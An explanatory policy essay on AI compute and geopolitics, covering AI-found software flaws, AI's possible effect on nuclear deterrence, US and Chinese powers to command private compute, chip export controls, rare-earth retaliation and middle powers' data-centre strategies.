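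Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent had been fixed, though many of the reports were recent. Someone has to write and test each fix, and then every user has to install it. AI can speed up the writing and testing, but a hospital or power company may wait months to update a working system for fear of disrupting it.

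For now, using AI to find software flaws favours the attacker. A government that finds a flaw can keep it secret, and one with more compute can find more of them. But few flaws lead to attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, and that attackers had exploited about 1.4 per cent of them, much the same share as before. That is still about 1,400 exploited flaws, at least twice as many as the year before.

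Breaking into a system also doesn't guarantee a strategic result. The best-known state cyberattack, Stuxnet, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. American and Israeli planners needed detailed knowledge of that plant, and Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. AI could make such operations quicker and cheaper to prepare. They would probably matter most at the start of a war, when losing radar or communications for a few hours could badly hurt the defender.

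### Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons protect a country from a richer rival only while some of them would survive a surprise attack. AI could undo that protection by helping the attacker find and destroy nearly all of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making arsenals harder to hide. AI strengthens their argument, because searching large amounts of imagery for a few mobile launchers is the kind of work that Maven does. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggesting that a state with far superior AI might be able to disable a rival's deterrent altogether, and that rivals would have reason to sabotage its AI projects before it could do so.

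Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, and Nikita Lalwani doubt this in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They argue that a first strike has to work almost perfectly, that the physical obstacles to tracking submarines and shooting down missiles are severe, and that nuclear states would adapt. Compute can't locate a submarine if no sensor has collected data on it. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by producing better decoys and false signals.

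The arithmetic favours the sceptics. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and the attacker destroys each with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost nil |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

After weeks of bombing Iran with control of the air and the world's best targeting software, the United States claimed to have destroyed between 82 and 90 per cent of the country's missiles, and it lowered its estimate during the campaign. A nuclear first strike would use far more powerful weapons, but it would have to succeed within minutes against a better-defended country that could fire back.

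The calculation could mislead if the launchers are not independent. An intruder in the rival's command network might stop every launch at once, which better methods of finding individual launchers could not do. This is the strongest reason to think that a lead in AI might matter, because extra compute seems to help most with hacking. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and would risk losing its own cities if the plan failed the first time. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the data are sparse and the judgement is very hard.

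Leaders might still trust a machine's forecast too much. A contributor to the CSIS Nuclear Network expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur as armed forces rely more on AI. Fear of a rival's AI can also do harm. If China or Russia believed that an American lead in AI threatened their arsenals, they could build more launchers or prepare to fire on the first warning of an attack. Preparing to fire on warning would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the strike they feared would never have worked.

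## State control of private compute, and denying compute to others

The Pentagon's trouble with Anthropic reflects how little compute governments own. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share at roughly a quarter. A government that wants to use this compute has to rent it or force the owners to provide it. Denying chips to a rival is easier because it only requires stopping a sale.

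### What Washington can order

The main American law for state control of private compute is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, explains its powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The mildest gives the government priority in buying a product that a company already sells. Federal agencies use it routinely, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate scarce goods and services among users. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but has barely used that power since.

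It is unclear whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell. Some federal agencies think it can, but the text doesn't clearly say so, and the regulations let companies refuse such orders by default. Cloud companies sell computing time every day, so an order for it should be on firmer legal ground than an order to retrain a model.

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea within days. It labelled the company a supply chain risk instead, so no court has ruled on the question. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes what companies do, though in this case it didn't.

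The Act is weaker than it was in 1950 because Congress let the powers to requisition property and set prices lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to renew them for five years with new conditions on priority orders and allocation. The administration was still invoking the Act in October, to increase fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). The use most closely related to compute was in April, when President Trump issued two determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects (Sofi, *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, 2026). These may help companies power more chips, but they don't give the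 government any chips of its own.

### What Beijing can order

Chinese law goes further. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the country mobilises. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the intelligence services. State-owned telecom companies run many data centres, and a state investor holds a small stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In ordinary times, officials probably get more influence from companies' dependence on them for loans, permits and approval to import chips than from these laws and shareholdings.

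Beijing has also tried to pool compute across regions, launching the National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022. In the CSIS paper, Harithas expects China to go further and gather its chips into a few huge clusters. Linking scattered data centres is a poor substitute for such clusters in large training runs, but it helps with inference and other work that can be split into small jobs.

The network's target was 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) by 2025. Harithas calculates that five American developers had about thirty times as much at the end of 2024, but that ratio is probably far too high. Harithas's conversion makes the target equal to only 75,000 H100s, about 4 per cent of China's total stock at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure probably counts a more demanding kind of calculation than the American one.

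### Compared with wartime mobilisation

Neither government publishes how much AI compute it uses. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, companies owned about 80 per cent of capacity in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Governments and universities owned at most about a fifth in 2025. Their true share is probably smaller, because public bodies usually announce their machines and companies often don't. These figures don't show how much capacity governments rent.

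If the American government had taken 42 per cent of the compute in the United States, the share of national income it spent on the Second World War in 1943, it would have had 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times China's total stock. It would have needed 12 per cent to match China.

Switching private compute to state use could also be quicker than converting car factories in 1942, which had to install new machinery before they could make weapons. A data centre can run different software the same day, although classified work needs isolated networks and staff with security clearances. But the machines are much less useful without the companies' engineers and models. Wartime governments mostly got what they wanted by paying well and closing civilian markets, and a government that seized data centres could easily lose the engineers.

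At short notice, China could probably mobilise a larger share of its compute than the United States could. Outside a major war, though, it would have to take chips from companies already short of them. The United States could divert a few per cent of its stock with much less harm to its economy.

### How export controls work

An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan has to follow them. Other rules, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, restrict exports of chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the first aim as choking off China's access to the future of AI.

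The controls have changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | The Biden administration blacklists 140 more companies and restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
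| April to July 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allows them again. In May it also says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS opens a route for licensed sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia stops selling the H200 to China |

Nvidia's H200 sales to China ran into trouble in both countries. Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been minimal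 (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. It allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000, which is a guess, that is about 80,000 H200s, or 4 per cent of the compute China had at the end of 2025.

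The November 2026 rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule closes most of the legal route to rented chips, provided that data centres find out who their customers really are.

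### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have clearly limited how much compute China has, because Huawei can't make up for the missing imports. The effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to see. Their lag behind American models has changed little since 2023, but it might have disappeared without the controls. Methods that need less compute, distillation and smuggled chips may also have made up for much of the shortage.

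Critics say that the controls push China to replace American chips with its own. James reports that Chinese chips already dominate China's market, and Harithas describes a Huawei plan to remove American components from its whole supply chain. The controls also cost American companies sales, and Jensen Huang has long argued that giving up the Chinese market harms the American technology industry. The Asia Society fears that the controls will cripple American makers of chip equipment and cites a New York Federal Reserve study that found they "impose significant costs" on the firms they are meant to protect.

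However, a growing domestic share is weak evidence that China is successfully replacing imported chips with its own. Suppose China adds 80 imported and 20 domestic chips each year, and the controls then cut imports to 10 while domestic output rises to 25. The domestic share rises from 20 to 71 per cent, but China adds 35 chips instead of 100. This is roughly how Huawei overtook Nvidia in China in 2025. Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of that effort.

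The two effects probably arrive at different times. China loses compute as soon as a sale stops, but new chip factories take many years to build. The controls are therefore more likely to help if the next few years matter most than if the competition lasts for decades. Harithas is more optimistic about the long run and expects the controls to matter most once a single training run needs millions of chips. That depends on Chinese chipmaking staying far behind, which the critics doubt.

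Frequent reversals of export controls encourage China to replace foreign chips with its own, without consistently denying it foreign chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that governments did not traditionally use export controls as bargaining tools. The controls are now part of trade negotiations. In November, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the company under investigation for smuggling, to avoid upsetting relations with China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)).

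### Retaliation through rare earths

China has similar leverage in rare earths, 17 metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in missile and electric-car magnets. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with chips, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

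The threat worked at least partly. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October measures for a year, while Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The United States made that concession despite its lead in compute. It would need years to build enough mines and refineries outside China, just as China would need years to replace advanced chips.

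Neither side has used its full leverage since. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January, as negotiations continued (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington published the remote-access rule a week later. About a week after that, China extended a separate suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and other minerals bound for the United States (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Beijing therefore did not respond to the rule by immediately cutting supply, but it kept the April licences, and the short extensions let it change course soon.

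### Compute and oil

If refusing compute can hurt a rival, a country that hosts a lot of it might gain the influence of an oil exporter. Leicht takes the idea seriously for the United Arab Emirates, whose company G42 agreed to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips in 2025. An "AI oil power" could earn money by renting out chips, restrict supply to raise prices, or supply a large economy that had neglected to build its own data centres, as Qatar supplied gas to Germany. It could also change sides in a confrontation between the United States and China. Leicht imagines a swing of two million H100-equivalents, more than China had at the end of 2025.

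Leicht takes 5 per cent of world supply as a rough threshold, because a major oil power in the 2010s produced about that share of the world's oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share could give a country leverage. The 1973 oil crisis gives this some support. Late that year, Arab producers removed about 7 per cent of the world's oil from the market, and the price roughly quadrupled. But they ended their embargo on the United States the next spring without the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

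Countries that import AI services can't stockpile them, whereas most rich oil importers keep at least 90 days' worth of imports in reserve. Leicht concludes that a cut in supply would hurt at once, so a state might need a smaller share of the market to have leverage than it would with oil. But exporters can't store AI services either. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, whereas an idle chip earns nothing and soon goes out of date, so a long embargo would cost a compute exporter more than it would an oil exporter.

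The compute market would also recover faster than the oil market. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a loss of 5 per cent sets the total back by about three weeks, since ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.056 years. At the 1.25-fold growth that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, the setback would be about twelve weeks. A loss of 5 per cent of the world's oil would take several years of ordinary growth to replace. Customers who rented from the embargoing country would suffer much more than average, especially if nobody else had spare machines.

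The most serious weakness is that Gulf states have their own energy but depend on others for chips. An oil exporter can keep pumping for decades if its customers turn hostile, but a Gulf state that hosts data centres needs American licences to replace its chips. If it lost those licences, its share of world compute would more than halve within a year at recent growth rates. It could seize the chips and change sides once, but they would soon become outdated. Iran's attacks on data centres in the region add another risk.

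Reaching 5 per cent will also be hard. In 2025, Leicht's best case for the UAE was perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's compute. But on Europe 2031's forecast, a 5 per cent share in 2031 would take nearly four campuses the size of the one planned in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf can more reliably offer speed. Leicht describes the ideal host as a place where chips are running soon after they are sent, and the UAE has the energy and political control to make that happen.

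### What a middle power gains

Most countries building data centres can't hope for even this much influence. Leicht sets out four domestic goals that could still justify the expense.

| Threshold | What it allows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | Running the most sensitive, vital or time-critical services at home, such as those that manage a power grid | Secure data centres and a forecast of the need |
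| Inference for the whole economy | Keeping AI services going if foreign suppliers cut them off | Far more capacity, often at higher cost than imports, and subsidies or rules to make firms use it |
| Narrow training | Building military or industrial models on confidential data | Possibly only a small number of the best chips |
| Frontier training | Competing with the leading laboratories | Enormous compute and top researchers |

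Leicht estimates that most middle powers' plans in 2025 were for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Whether such a stock could serve a whole economy depends on how efficient AI becomes, so Leicht calls the amount needed a moving target. Germany, for example, has about 46 million workers, so one AI worker for every ten human workers would mean 4.6 million AI workers. They would need 4.6 million H100-equivalents if each used one, but only 46,000 if each used a hundredth of one.

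Specialised inference looks like the best value, because a country can meet its most urgent needs with fairly few chips. The case has grown stronger since Leicht wrote. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. A country with its own data centres could respond by running open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones, whereas a country that rented all its compute abroad might lose access to the computers as well as the models.

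A middle power that owns chips still depends on imports to replace them. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters or parent companies. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence while a qualifying American company in Malaysia does not.

Some middle powers have more leverage from supplying chipmakers than they could get from data centres. The Netherlands has only a small share of the world's compute, but its company ASML supplies chipmakers with lithography machines. This has also brought it American pressure, and a bill before the Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.
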